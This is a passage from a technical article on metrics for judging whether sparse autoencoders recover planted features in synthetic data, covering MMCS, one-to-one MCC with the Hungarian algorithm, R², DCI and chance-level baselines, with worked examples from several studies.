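and falls quickly beyond that point, so the largest cosine is rarely much higher. For 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, this gives 0.40. The bound is slightly generous, and the exact distribution gives an average of about 0.35. A threshold of 0.8 is safe here, because the probability that a given feature reaches it by luck is below one in ten billion.

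The number of latents has a weak effect, because it enters through a logarithm. Using 32 times as many latents in 100 dimensions raises the chance level only from 0.40 to 0.48. Dimension matters more. With 3,200 latents in 1,000 dimensions, the chance level is just 0.13, so raw scores from data of different dimensions are not comparable.

*Research update: Sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early follow-up to the 2022 report, found scores at the chance level in practice. It compared two SAEs, with 1,024 and 8,192 latents, trained on 128-dimensional activations from a small language model. The best cosines for the smaller SAE's latents clustered near 1 and near 0.3. Below 0.5, their distribution was almost the same as for two random dictionaries of those sizes. The formula gives an upper estimate of 0.38 for this case, which is, as expected, a little above the lower cluster.

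Subtracting the chance level can change the relative difference between two scores. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer's main processing block are active at a time. The block's output is therefore a sparse sum of known vectors. An SAE trained to reconstruct that output reached an MMCS of 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the output from the block's input, reached 0.709, about 53% higher. With 8,192 latents in 256 dimensions, the chance level is 0.27. The transcoder is 0.44 above chance and the SAE 0.20, so the transcoder's margin is more than twice as large. This baseline assumes that random latents are spread evenly over all directions. If the neuron vectors are concentrated in part of the space, random latents from the same part would score higher.

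### Good reconstruction with few features recovered

The synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues applies a threshold of 0.8 to the 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions described earlier. They matched the SAEs to the generator, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per sample. They compared TopK with three other designs:

- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so individual samples may use more or fewer than 20.
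- JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own.

In the first test, all features fired at the same rate. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data.

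In the second test, described earlier, features fired at uneven rates, from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in a hundred. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. The three weaker designs may have improved because the most frequent features fired ten times as often as in the first test.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also call its advantage an artifact of the simple data. On a real language model, TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. This result is weak evidence about feature recovery, though, because they argue that those tests can't establish it.

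The mismatch between reconstruction and recovery also appears on more complicated synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a JumpReLU SAE with 100 explained almost the same share of variance (89.7% and 88.9%), but their MMCS scores were 0.644 and 0.499.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a design called Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain whatever the previous ones left over. As they packed the same planted features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose but its agreement with the planted directions fell. They conclude that this more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

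### Could equivalent bases explain the low scores?

A low MMCS can be a false negative, as the plane-rotated dictionary shows. However, a theorem about independent component analysis rules out the possibility that the SAEs in the Korznikov experiment found a different but equally correct basis. The spark condition also counts against this possibility, but the theorem does so without limiting the number of active features.

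*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) reviews this theorem, which applies even when there are more hidden variables than dimensions. If the variables are independent, none is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel, then the data distribution determines the directions up to order and scale. The theorem rules out only rival descriptions that also have independent variables, and no more of them than the original.

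The covariance matrix alone isn't enough to identify the directions, because many sets of directions produce the same one. The extra information comes from higher-order statistics called cumulants. Gaussian variables make recovery harder because all their cumulants above the second order are zero. Wang and Seigal prove that recovery is still possible with one Gaussian variable for almost every choice of up to $n(n-1)/2$ directions in $n$ dimensions, or 4,950 when $n = 100$.

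The Korznikov generator meets the conditions of the simpler theorem. Its features fire independently, each coefficient is zero on most samples and positive on the rest, and random directions are almost never parallel. The planted basis is therefore determined up to order and positive scaling, neither of which affects MMCS. Every equivalent basis would score exactly 1, so the low scores are real failures to find the planted one. TopK's 99.9% also shows that SAEs can recover the planted directions when firing rates are equal.

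When firing rates vary, a lack of data may explain some of the missing features. The theorem assumes that the full distribution is known, but the rarest features fire only about once in 316,000 samples. Plascencia found poor recovery even without such rare features. In one setting, each of the 256 features fired independently on one sample in 32, so by the same theorem the planted basis is unique. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine was 0.58, against a chance level of 0.42, and no feature reached 0.90 in any of the 20 training runs. Plascencia points out that this result measures how far these trained SAEs fell short of recovery and doesn't show that recovery is impossible in principle.

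## What changes when each planted feature must have its own latent?

One-to-one matching prevents planted features from sharing a latent, which MMCS allows. It also makes the matches depend on each other, because a latent matched to one feature is no longer available to the others.

### The best one-to-one pairing

Suppose three planted features and three latents have these cosines:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
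|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Feature 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

MMCS averages the largest number in each row, which gives 0.8 but uses latent 1 twice. Greedy matching is a simple way to avoid the repeat. It takes the largest number in the whole table, crosses out its row and column, and continues with what remains. This picks 0.9 and then 0.7, which leaves feature 2 with latent 2 at 0.1, for an average of 0.57. Giving latent 1 to feature 2 and latent 2 to feature 1 instead lowers feature 1's score by 0.1 and raises feature 2's by 0.7, so the average rises to 0.77.

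Finding the pairing with the highest total is called the assignment problem. Three features allow six pairings, but 16 features allow about 21 trillion, so trying them all is impractical. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the table's size.

The algorithm also proves that its pairing has the highest possible total. It gives each row and column a numerical label, chosen so that the two labels for any cell add up to at least the cosine in that cell. A complete pairing uses each row and column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all the labels. In the table above, row labels of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 and column labels of 0.1, 0 and 0 meet this condition and add up to 2.3. The pairing with cosines of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 also adds up to 2.3, so no other pairing has a higher total.

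One-to-one matching finds the best overall pairing, but individual features may not get their closest latent. Feature 1 is closest to latent 1 but is matched to latent 2. With a threshold of 0.85, feature 1 would count as recovered if each feature could use its closest latent, but it counts as missed under one-to-one matching.

### From independent component analysis to sparse autoencoders

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the average similarity over the best one-to-one pairing. For $L$ latents and $N$ planted features, Song and colleagues define it as

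$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \lvert \cos(d_i, w_j) \rvert$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings with $\min(L, N)$ pairs.

The score's name comes from independent component analysis. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the score to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), who wanted to measure how well a method had recovered hidden signals, and to Khemakhem and colleagues (2020). There, a signal is a list of values, one per sample. The calculation takes the absolute Pearson correlation between every true signal and every learned one, solves the assignment problem to pair them one-to-one, and averages the correlations of the pairs.

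Chanin credits a 2025 paper by O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt with introducing the matched score that SAE researchers now use on synthetic data. This score compares directions instead of activations. The two calculations are closely related, since the Pearson correlation of two lists is the cosine between them after subtracting each list's mean. But the score for directions uses no samples, so it doesn't measure when a latent fires. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents, as Chanin did in the test described earlier, therefore leaves this MCC unchanged.

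### Several formulas with the same name

Papers also use "MCC" for scores that ignore quite different changes:

- **Correlation of activations.** This is the original form, and Joshi and colleagues analyse how correlations among the true factors distort it. It ignores order, sign and scale, and also any constant added to a latent's activation.
- **Rank correlation.** *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) uses Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the order of the values. A latent whose activation is the cube of the true coefficient gets a perfect score.
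- **Correlation after a linear fit.** *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) calls the original form strong MCC and adds a weak MCC, which first fits a linear map between the true and learned variables. Weak MCC would give the line-mixed dictionary a perfect score, because a linear map can undo the mixing of A and B.
- **A plain maximum.** Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, use the abbreviation for a "mean-max correlation coefficient". For every pair of a true and a learned parameter, they train a small neural network to predict the first from the second, and they record the share of variance that it explains. They then average the best result for each true parameter. One learned parameter may therefore be the match for several true ones, just as in MMCS.

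These differences make published values hard to compare. Even for a simple linear relationship, a correlation of 0.7 is 0.49 when reported as the share of variance explained.

In the versions that use activations, chance correlations can inflate the score if the same samples determine both the pairing and the score, especially when samples are few. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* therefore suggests choosing the pairing on one part of the data and computing the score on the other.

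### What to divide by

Song and colleagues divide by the number of pairs, which is the smaller of the number of latents and the number of features. The average therefore leaves out any surplus latents, or any planted features without a partner when there are too few latents. A dictionary with $e_1$ as its only latent would therefore get a perfect score in the running example.

Dividing the same total by the number of features or by the number of latents reveals these omissions. The table shows the results for the five dictionaries from the running example and for a sixth that leaves out B.

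| Learned dictionary | Admissible? | MCC | Total ÷ features | Total ÷ latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rescaled | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plane-rotated | Yes | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Line-mixed | No | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Split | Depends on the assumptions | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Merged | No | 0.902 | 0.677 | 0.902 |
| B missing ($e_1, e_3, e_4$) | No | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The merged dictionary has three latents, so it forms three pairs, with cosines 0.707, 1 and 1. These sum to 2.707, which is 0.902 when divided by the three pairs and 0.677 when divided by the four features. The split dictionary has four perfect pairs and one unpaired latent, so it scores 1 when averaged over the pairs and 0.8 when averaged over its five latents. In every row, MCC equals the higher of the other two scores.

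One-to-one matching corrects one of the errors in MMCS, which can rank the merged dictionary above the one that leaves out B. The merged latent can now match A or B but not both, so the merged dictionary scores lower than the one that leaves out B, whichever number the total is divided by.

The total is more informative when reported both per latent and per feature. The per-latent figure gives the average quality of the latents, like precision, and the per-feature figure gives the average recovery of the features, like recall, with anything unpaired counting as zero. The per-feature figure alone allows any number of useless latents, while the per-latent figure alone penalises every wide dictionary. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, with 16,000 latents for 1,000 planted features, the per-latent figure couldn't exceed 0.0625 even with perfect recovery.

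Changing the score's denominator cannot distinguish the plane-rotated dictionary from the line-mixed one. In each dictionary, two latents each match a stored direction exactly, and the other two each have an absolute cosine of 0.71 with both remaining directions. The two tables of absolute cosines are therefore identical except for the order of their rows and columns. Any score that uses only such a table and treats all stored directions alike gives both dictionaries the same result. To tell them apart, a score needs information about which stored directions belong to the same feature.

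### Sign flips

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a latent pointing in the opposite direction to a feature counts as a perfect match. That suits signed coefficients, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same formula on data whose coefficients are never negative. If $-e_1$ replaces $e_1$ in the running example, MCC stays at 1, even though this flip is not admissible.

Such latents are probably rare in trained SAEs, because a latent along $-e_1$ moves the reconstruction away from every sample that contains A. Still, the ordinary cosine would be the better choice for these features. *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues, 2024) runs the Hungarian algorithm on ordinary cosines to compare mutation patterns in cancer genomes. Its vectors have no negative entries, so no cosine is negative and taking absolute values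 would change nothing. The choice between ordinary and absolute cosines matters when directions can point anywhere and only the coefficients have to be non-negative.

The ordinary cosine gives the wrong result for feature C, though. Rotating C's axes by 180 degrees is admissible, but it lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 unless the formula takes absolute values. A single sign rule for the whole table will therefore be wrong either for A and B or for C.

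### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

The small experiment by Song and colleagues avoids most of these problems. In it, TopK reached an MCC of 0.97 and a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty reached 0.63. The experiment's coefficients take both signs. The SAEs have 16 latents for 16 features, so the denominator makes no difference. The TopK SAE also keeps the correct number of active latents.

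The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is hardly better than chance. In 8 dimensions, two random directions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.6 about 9% of the time, so on average one or two of 16 random latents will be that close to a given planted feature. After one-to-one matching, a random dictionary would score about 0.6. The gap between the two designs is therefore larger than it appears from the raw scores.

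Song and colleagues also tried unequal numbers of latents and planted features, with 8 features active per sample. With 160 latents for 80 features, MCC was 0.95. Nearly every feature therefore had a good match, but the score excludes the 80 unmatched latents. Dividing the same total by all 160 latents would give at most 0.475.

With 80 latents for 800 features, MCC fell to 0.75, which Song and colleagues attribute to the SAE's inability to represent all the features. But the formula leaves out the missing features, so an SAE that matched any 80 of the 800 exactly would score 1. The lower score means that many of the 80 latents had no close match among the planted features, perhaps because they were mixtures. Averaged over all 800 features, with unmatched features counted as 0, the score would be 0.075 out of a possible 0.1.

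When features differ in frequency, MCC mostly measures how well the common ones are recovered. In another test, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten clusters of 80 and made the second cluster half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. They used the Hungarian algorithm to see which clusters the 80 latents belonged to. The number of latents in each cluster was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.4. By that rule, the most frequent cluster gets about 38 latents and the rarest one or two. The frequent clusters also had better matches, so almost half of the pairs in the average came from the cluster that was easiest to recover.

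### A benchmark with 16,384 features

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a much larger test and has some of the structure researchers expect in language models. About two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only when its more general parent does, and features with the same parent never fire together. Firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%, and an average of 34 features fire per sample.

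The 35 SAEs that Chanin trained on this data had MCC scores between 0.56 and 0.79. The absolute cosine between a planted direction and its closest planted neighbour averages about 0.15, and a random latent would be about as close to its best match. A score of 0.56 here is therefore much better evidence of recovery than 0.63 in the 8-dimensional test. MCC also separated SAEs that an easier test could not, because for almost all of them a classifier that read 16 latents could tell whether a given feature was firing with an accuracy above 0.99.

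In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the Matryoshka design had the highest MCC, although it reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data best but had a low MCC. This pattern persisted when they changed the correlations between features, the firing rates and the depth of the trees.

All these SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin's perfect answer still achieves the maximum MCC of 1, even though it is missing 12,288 features. Dividing by all 16,384 features would lower the maximum to 0.25 and the trained SAEs' scores to between 0.14 and 0.20.

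Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs narrow on purpose, because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. They want to know whether each latent represents a real feature, and dividing by the number of latents measures this. It also leaves the ranking unchanged as long as all the SAEs have the same width. Comparisons across widths are less reliable. An SAE with 1,024 perfect latents would score 1, compared with 0.79 for their best SAE, but its average over all the features would be only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for theirs.

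### Duplicates, mixtures and firing

One-to-one matching penalises duplicate latents in a narrow SAE, but not in the running example's split dictionary. The difference is that the benchmark has spare features, so if two latents have the same direction, one gets the matching feature and the other has to pair with an unrelated one, at a cosine of about 0.15. If half of the 4,096 latents exactly match different features and the other half are copies of them, MCC is about 0.58, whereas MMCS averaged over latents is 1.

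An SAE in which every latent is an equal mixture of three features, with no feature used twice, would also have an MCC of about 0.58. The uniqueness score, however, is 0.5 for the SAE with copies and 1 for the SAE with mixtures. High uniqueness with a middling MCC therefore suggests that the latents are mixtures or otherwise inaccurate, rather than duplicates.

The benchmark's third score, F1, measures whether latents fire on the right samples. It pairs each latent with the planted feature closest in direction and treats the latent's firing as a prediction that the feature is active. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects, and

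$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best SAE, a Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the correct labels to train linear classifiers, called probes, for the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. They had advantages over an SAE, including a separately tuned threshold for each feature. But their scores show that a linear classifier can detect these features almost perfectly, so superposition alone doesn't explain the SAEs' errors.

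F1 can also move in the opposite direction from MCC. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more from sample to sample, MCC rose for every SAE design and F1 fell. They argue that strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak firings become hard to distinguish from the overlap between other features. At the highest variation, the standard SAE with a simple sparsity penalty had the best MCC, and they could not explain why.

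F1 would usually reveal a sign flip, because a latent that points away from its feature tends not to fire when the feature does. But F1 doesn't use one-to-one matching, so two copies of the same latent can pair with the same feature and each get full credit. The SAE with 2,048 copies could therefore reach a perfect F1 if all its latents fired on the right samples.

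## When do activation correlations give the wrong verdict?

The original form of MCC correlates latent activations with true coefficients, so its value depends on the samples as well as on what the latents represent. Joshi and colleagues worked out how this leads to errors. They computed activations by formula from random true coefficients, for example by adding two coefficients. Most of their tests used five features and 1,000 samples.

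They focused on the three scores researchers use most. Among 62 papers on recovering hidden variables, they found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on a score called DCI.

### R² and DCI

R² measures how well a probe, usually a linear one, predicts the true coefficients from all the activations together. If $\hat c_j$ is the prediction for coefficient $c_j$ and $\bar c_j$ is the coefficient's mean, then

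$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\sum (c_j - \hat c_j)^2}{\sum (c_j - \bar c_j)^2}$$

where the sums run over samples that the probe did not train on. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The final score is the average over features. A linear probe can undo any invertible linear mixing, so R² targets the affine class.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced DCI, which also trains a probe for each feature but then looks inside it. They record how much each latent contributes to each prediction, for instance through the size of its weight. Disentanglement (D) is high if each latent matters for only one feature, completeness (C) if each feature needs only one latent, and informativeness (I) if the predictions are accurate. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of latent $i$'s total importance that goes to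 feature $j$. With $N$ features, the latent's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} p_{ij} \log_N p_{ij}$$

A latent's score is 1 if all its importance goes to one feature and 0 if its importance is spread evenly across the features. The overall score, DCI-D, gives more weight to latents with more total importance.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove in *DCI-ES* that if D, C and I are all 1, the probe is linear and there are as many latents as features, then the activations match the coefficients up to order and sign, once both have unit variance. With a nonlinear probe and a suitable measure of importance, the activations match the coefficients up to order and an invertible function of each coefficient, but a DCI-D of 1 alone guarantees neither result.

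The table gives both scores for the running example, with a linear probe, equal variances for A and B, and importances that add up to 1 for each stored coefficient.

| Learned dictionary | Admissible? | R² | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rescaled | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Plane-rotated | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Line-mixed | No | 1 | 0.75 |
| Split | Depends on the assumptions | 1 | 1 |
| Merged | No | 0.75 | 0.75 |

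R² does not penalise rotating C's plane, but it does not penalise mixing A with B either. DCI-D penalises both equally. Eastwood and Williams had already pointed out that if the data determine some coefficients only up to rotation, informativeness remains valid, but disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

### Four desired properties

Joshi and colleagues propose four properties that a recovery score should have:

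- **Correlation.** For a fixed formula from coefficients to activations, the score doesn't change when the coefficients become correlated.
- **Redundancy.** The score is 1 if the latents capture every coefficient that can vary freely, and below 1 otherwise.
- **Extra latents.** Adding latents doesn't change the score if the same features remain recoverable up to the same class.
- **Noise.** Activations that are independent of the data score about 0.

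None of the scores they tested has all four. These scores include two less common ones: MIG, which compares the two latents that share the most information with a feature, and T-MEX, which relies on independence tests.

| Score | Correlation | Redundancy | Extra latents | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (Pearson or Spearman) | No | No | No | No |
| R² | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DCI-D | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
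| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | No | No | Partly |

### Correlated features

Take three coefficients $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3$ with mean 0 and variance 1. $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ have correlation $\rho$, and $Z_1$ is uncorrelated with both. One latent copies $Z_1$, and the other two both equal $Z_2 + Z_3$. The covariance of $Z_2$ with the sum is $1 + \rho$, and the variance of the sum is $2 + 2\rho$, so

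$$\text{Corr}(Z_2,\, Z_2 + Z_3) = \frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

The same holds for $Z_3$. Both ways of pairing the last two latents give the same total, and therefore

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\right)$$

The score rises from 0.805 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.983 at $\rho = 0.9$, although the latents are computed in the same way. As $\rho$ approaches −1, it falls to 0.33.

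This example involves more than mixing. Because two latents are identical, no probe can recover the difference between $Z_2$ and $Z_3$. Joshi and colleagues therefore also analyse a mixture that loses nothing, in which the last two latents are $Z_2 + \varepsilon Z_3$ and $\varepsilon Z_2 + Z_3$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $r$ is the correlation of each of these two latents with its matched coefficient, then

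$$r = \frac{1+\rho\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1+2\rho\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}}, \qquad \text{MCC} = \frac{1+2r}{3}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the score rises from 0.829 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.985 at $\rho = 0.9$. It reaches its minimum of 0.624 at $\rho = -0.9$ and approaches 1 as $\rho$ nears 1 or −1.

They state this last result for linear mixtures in general, but it depends on the mixture. Suppose the last two latents are $Z_2 + Z_3$ and $Z_2 - Z_3$, which is how the line-mixed dictionary combines A and B. The same covariance calculation gives

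$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}\right)$$

This score falls from 0.805 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.733 at $\rho = 0.9$, and approaches 0.667 as $\rho \to 1$. The sum becomes a near-perfect match for either coefficient, but the difference matches neither. Correlation can therefore bias MCC in either direction, and scores from generators with different correlations aren't comparable.

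Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, use the same kind of three-variable mixture to argue that MCC can't detect entanglement among causally related variables. They put the MCC at exactly 1, but the formulas above show that it only approaches 1, and only for some mixtures.

Correlation between coefficients can also raise R², despite the "Yes" in the table. If two latents both equal $Z_2 + Z_3$, a linear probe explains a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance of $Z_2$ and of $Z_3$, so the average R² rises from 0.667 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.967 at $\rho = 0.9$. When the mixing is invertible, correlation has no effect because R² is always 1. In the same example, MCC is 0.805 at $\rho = 0$, higher than the R² of 0.667, which contradicts the remark in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that MCC is the more conservative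 score because it can't exceed R².

An experiment by Yao and colleagues shows that R² may reveal little about what a single latent contains. They trained a latent to represent one of three causally related variables. It predicted that variable with an R² of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80. When they mixed the other two variables into the latent, the R² values for those two fell to 0.54 and 0.66.

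DCI-D tends to make the opposite error. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, it dropped almost to zero for moderately mixed latents, which made them look as bad as latents with no information. It can also fall below 1 for a perfect encoder. If one coefficient is the cube of another, a nonlinear probe can predict both coefficients from either latent, so each latent appears to represent two features.

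A researcher with a generator can reduce these distortions by computing the scores on samples where every coefficient is drawn independently. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) trains on correlated data but computes the scores on uncorrelated samples. However, an SAE's latents may fire differently on combinations that were rare in training. Averaging over many features can also hide a problem that affects only two of them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found no clear trend in standard scores as the correlation between two features increased, even on uncorrelated test data, but DCI revealed the entanglement once the comparison was restricted to that pair.

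Correlation between concepts may also change what an SAE learns, and a score should detect that change. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) made two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, increasingly correlated in the text used to train SAEs. For one SAE design, the best correlation between a concept and a single latent held steady until the training correlation reached about 0.5, then declined. For another design, trained on differences between pairs of inputs, it was stable throughout.

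### Missing and redundant features

In the omission test, Joshi and colleagues started with ten independent features and removed latents one at a time, leaving the rest perfect. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one latent was left. R² fell in proportion to the number of features kept, to about 0.1.

The cause is again a denominator that counts only matched pairs. *CausalVerse* (2025) divides by the number of true variables instead. If missing variables count as zero, the same single latent then scores 0.1.

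The result for DCI-D depends on how the calculation treats features that no latent can predict. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI-D tends to 1 if these features have zero importance, because the features then drop out of the average. But they also report a test in which DCI-D declined steadily. Normalisation could explain the difference. The definition in *DCI-ES* requires the importances for each feature to add up to 1. If only one latent remains, it must have importance 1 for all ten features, including the nine it carries no information about, so DCI-D is 0.

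Whether an omission matters also depends on how the features are related. Joshi and colleagues define the effective dimensionality as

$$d_{\text{eff}} = d - k$$

where $d$ is the number of coefficients and $k$ is the number of independent equations that constrain them. In their electrical circuit, temperature, resistance, current and voltage obey two such equations, so $d_{\text{eff}} = 2$.

They repeated the omission test with ten coefficients, one of which was the cube of another. R² and DCI-D stayed near 1 when only the latent for the cube was missing, because a probe could predict the cube from the latent for the original coefficient. In a further test, the redundant coefficient depended on two others jointly, as voltage depends on current and resistance. R² and DCI-D fell when its latent was removed, while MCC stayed at 1 as before. This false alarm probably comes from the probe, since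 a probe given the right combination of latents as an input could predict the missing coefficient.

For planted features, however, a high score after either omission would be misleading, because a dictionary that lacks a planted direction can't reconstruct the data even if a probe can predict the missing coefficient. The redundancy property is suitable for testing whether information survives, but too lenient for testing whether the SAE found every planted direction.

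### Features spread over several latents

A feature can also be fully recoverable without any single latent representing it. Joshi and colleagues replaced each coefficient $z$ with two latents, $\sin z$ and $\cos z$. For larger numbers of latents, they divided the coefficient's range into intervals and made exactly one latent active in each. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per feature to about 0.65 with ten, because it counts only one latent per feature. DCI-D stayed near 1 because each latent still carried information about only one feature.

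This can happen by accident with feature C if the file stores the angle $\theta$ instead of the two coefficients $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. When measured from −180° to 180°, $\theta$ has a correlation of only 0.78 with $\sin\theta$ and zero with $\cos\theta$. An encoder that returns both coefficients perfectly would therefore score no more than 0.78 for C.

Extra latents can also raise the score of a bad encoder. When every latent was a linear mixture of all five coefficients, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per feature to about 0.80 with ten. MCC rose too, which makes sense because a larger set of mixtures is more likely to include one close to any given coefficient. R² had a different weakness, collapsing when the latents included nonlinear functions of several coefficients, even though other latents still represented each coefficient separately.

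DCI's completeness score helps distinguish these cases. Mueller and colleagues computed it for SAEs on two language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement and informativeness were high, but completeness was low, and a probe generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy levelled off.

### The chance level for activations

The last test used random activations unrelated to the data. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 with half as many latents as samples and the same number of latents as features. R² stayed near 0 because they tested the probe on new samples.

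High chance scores arise because MCC selects the best matches from many candidates. The correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ values varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $m$ such correlations is typically about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations from zero, so the chance level is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

*Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) proves a closely related law. The largest correlation among all pairs of $m$ independent lists approaches $2\sqrt{\ln m / n}$, provided that $\ln m$ is small compared with $n$ and the values are bounded. This is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$ because there are about $m^2/2$ pairs.

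The case that scored 0.83 had ten latents and 20 samples, for which the formula gives only 0.48. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the small sample and the rough approximation. That can't be the full explanation, because the largest of ten chance correlations over 20 samples averages only about 0.42. For scores that need a probe, they set aside a fifth of the data for testing. If they also computed MCC on that fifth, they used only four samples, and the expected score would be about 0.85.

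The formula depends on $m$ only through its logarithm, so their advice to keep $m/n$ below 0.1 is a poor guide. At a ratio of 0.1, the chance level is 0.21 for ten latents (100 samples) and 0.02 for 4,096 latents (40,960 samples). Keeping the chance level below 0.1 takes about 460 samples for ten latents and 1,660 for 4,096. The rule is therefore too lenient for small dictionaries and stricter than necessary for large ones.

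Sparse features need more samples than the formula suggests. Suppose there are 4,096 random latents and 10,000 samples, and each latent and each planted feature is on for ten samples and off for the rest. The formula gives a chance level of 0.04. But about 40 latents will share one active sample with any given feature, which produces a correlation of 0.1. For roughly one feature in six, some latent will share two, which produces a correlation of 0.2.

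Joshi and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting the score of a random encoder. For sparse latents, a suitable baseline shuffles each latent's activations across samples, which preserves how often the latent fires. Using separate samples for pairing and scoring reduces the bias itself. Similarly, *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) computes weak MCC by fitting the linear map on half the data and applying it to the rest.

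### Which errors also affect decoder directions

Comparing decoder directions with planted directions requires no samples, so correlated firing can't distort the cosines. In the running example, $p$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $e_1$ however often A and B fire together. But overlap between planted directions affects cosines in the same way that correlation between coefficients affects activation correlations. The earlier formula for the cosine of a latent halfway between two planted directions, $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, also gives the correlation of $Z_2$ with $Z_2 + Z_3$.

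Omission affects both kinds of MCC, because both can use the same denominator. Spreading a feature over several latents can lower the activation correlation without lowering the cosine. For example, if ten latents each fire for a different range of A's strength, they can all have the direction $e_1$. The best cosine is then 1, although no single latent's activations follow A's coefficient closely.

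The chance level has the same formula in both cases, but for directions $n$ is the number of dimensions. Cai and Jiang's law covers directions too, because it applies to plain cosines between random vectors with mean zero. With 3,200 latents, the chance level is 0.40 for directions in 100 dimensions and 0.04 for dense activations over 10,000 samples. Generating more data lowers the second figure but not the first, because the generator fixes the number of dimensions.

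It is unclear how often trained SAEs make the errors that Joshi and colleagues constructed. For example, an SAE with a tight sparsity limit is unlikely to learn a dense mixture of every coefficient. Their analysis also leaves out discrete features and encoders with random outputs. Planted features are partly discrete, because their coefficients are exactly zero on most samples. The formulas for correlated mixtures still apply, because they use only variances and correlations, but the scores measured with Gaussian coefficients may not hold for planted features.

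## How is recovery scored when a planted feature is a subspace?

No score so far can accept the plane-rotated dictionary and reject the line-mixed one. To score feature C fairly, a researcher has to compare the learned plane with the planted plane, regardless of which axes each file lists.

### Principal angles

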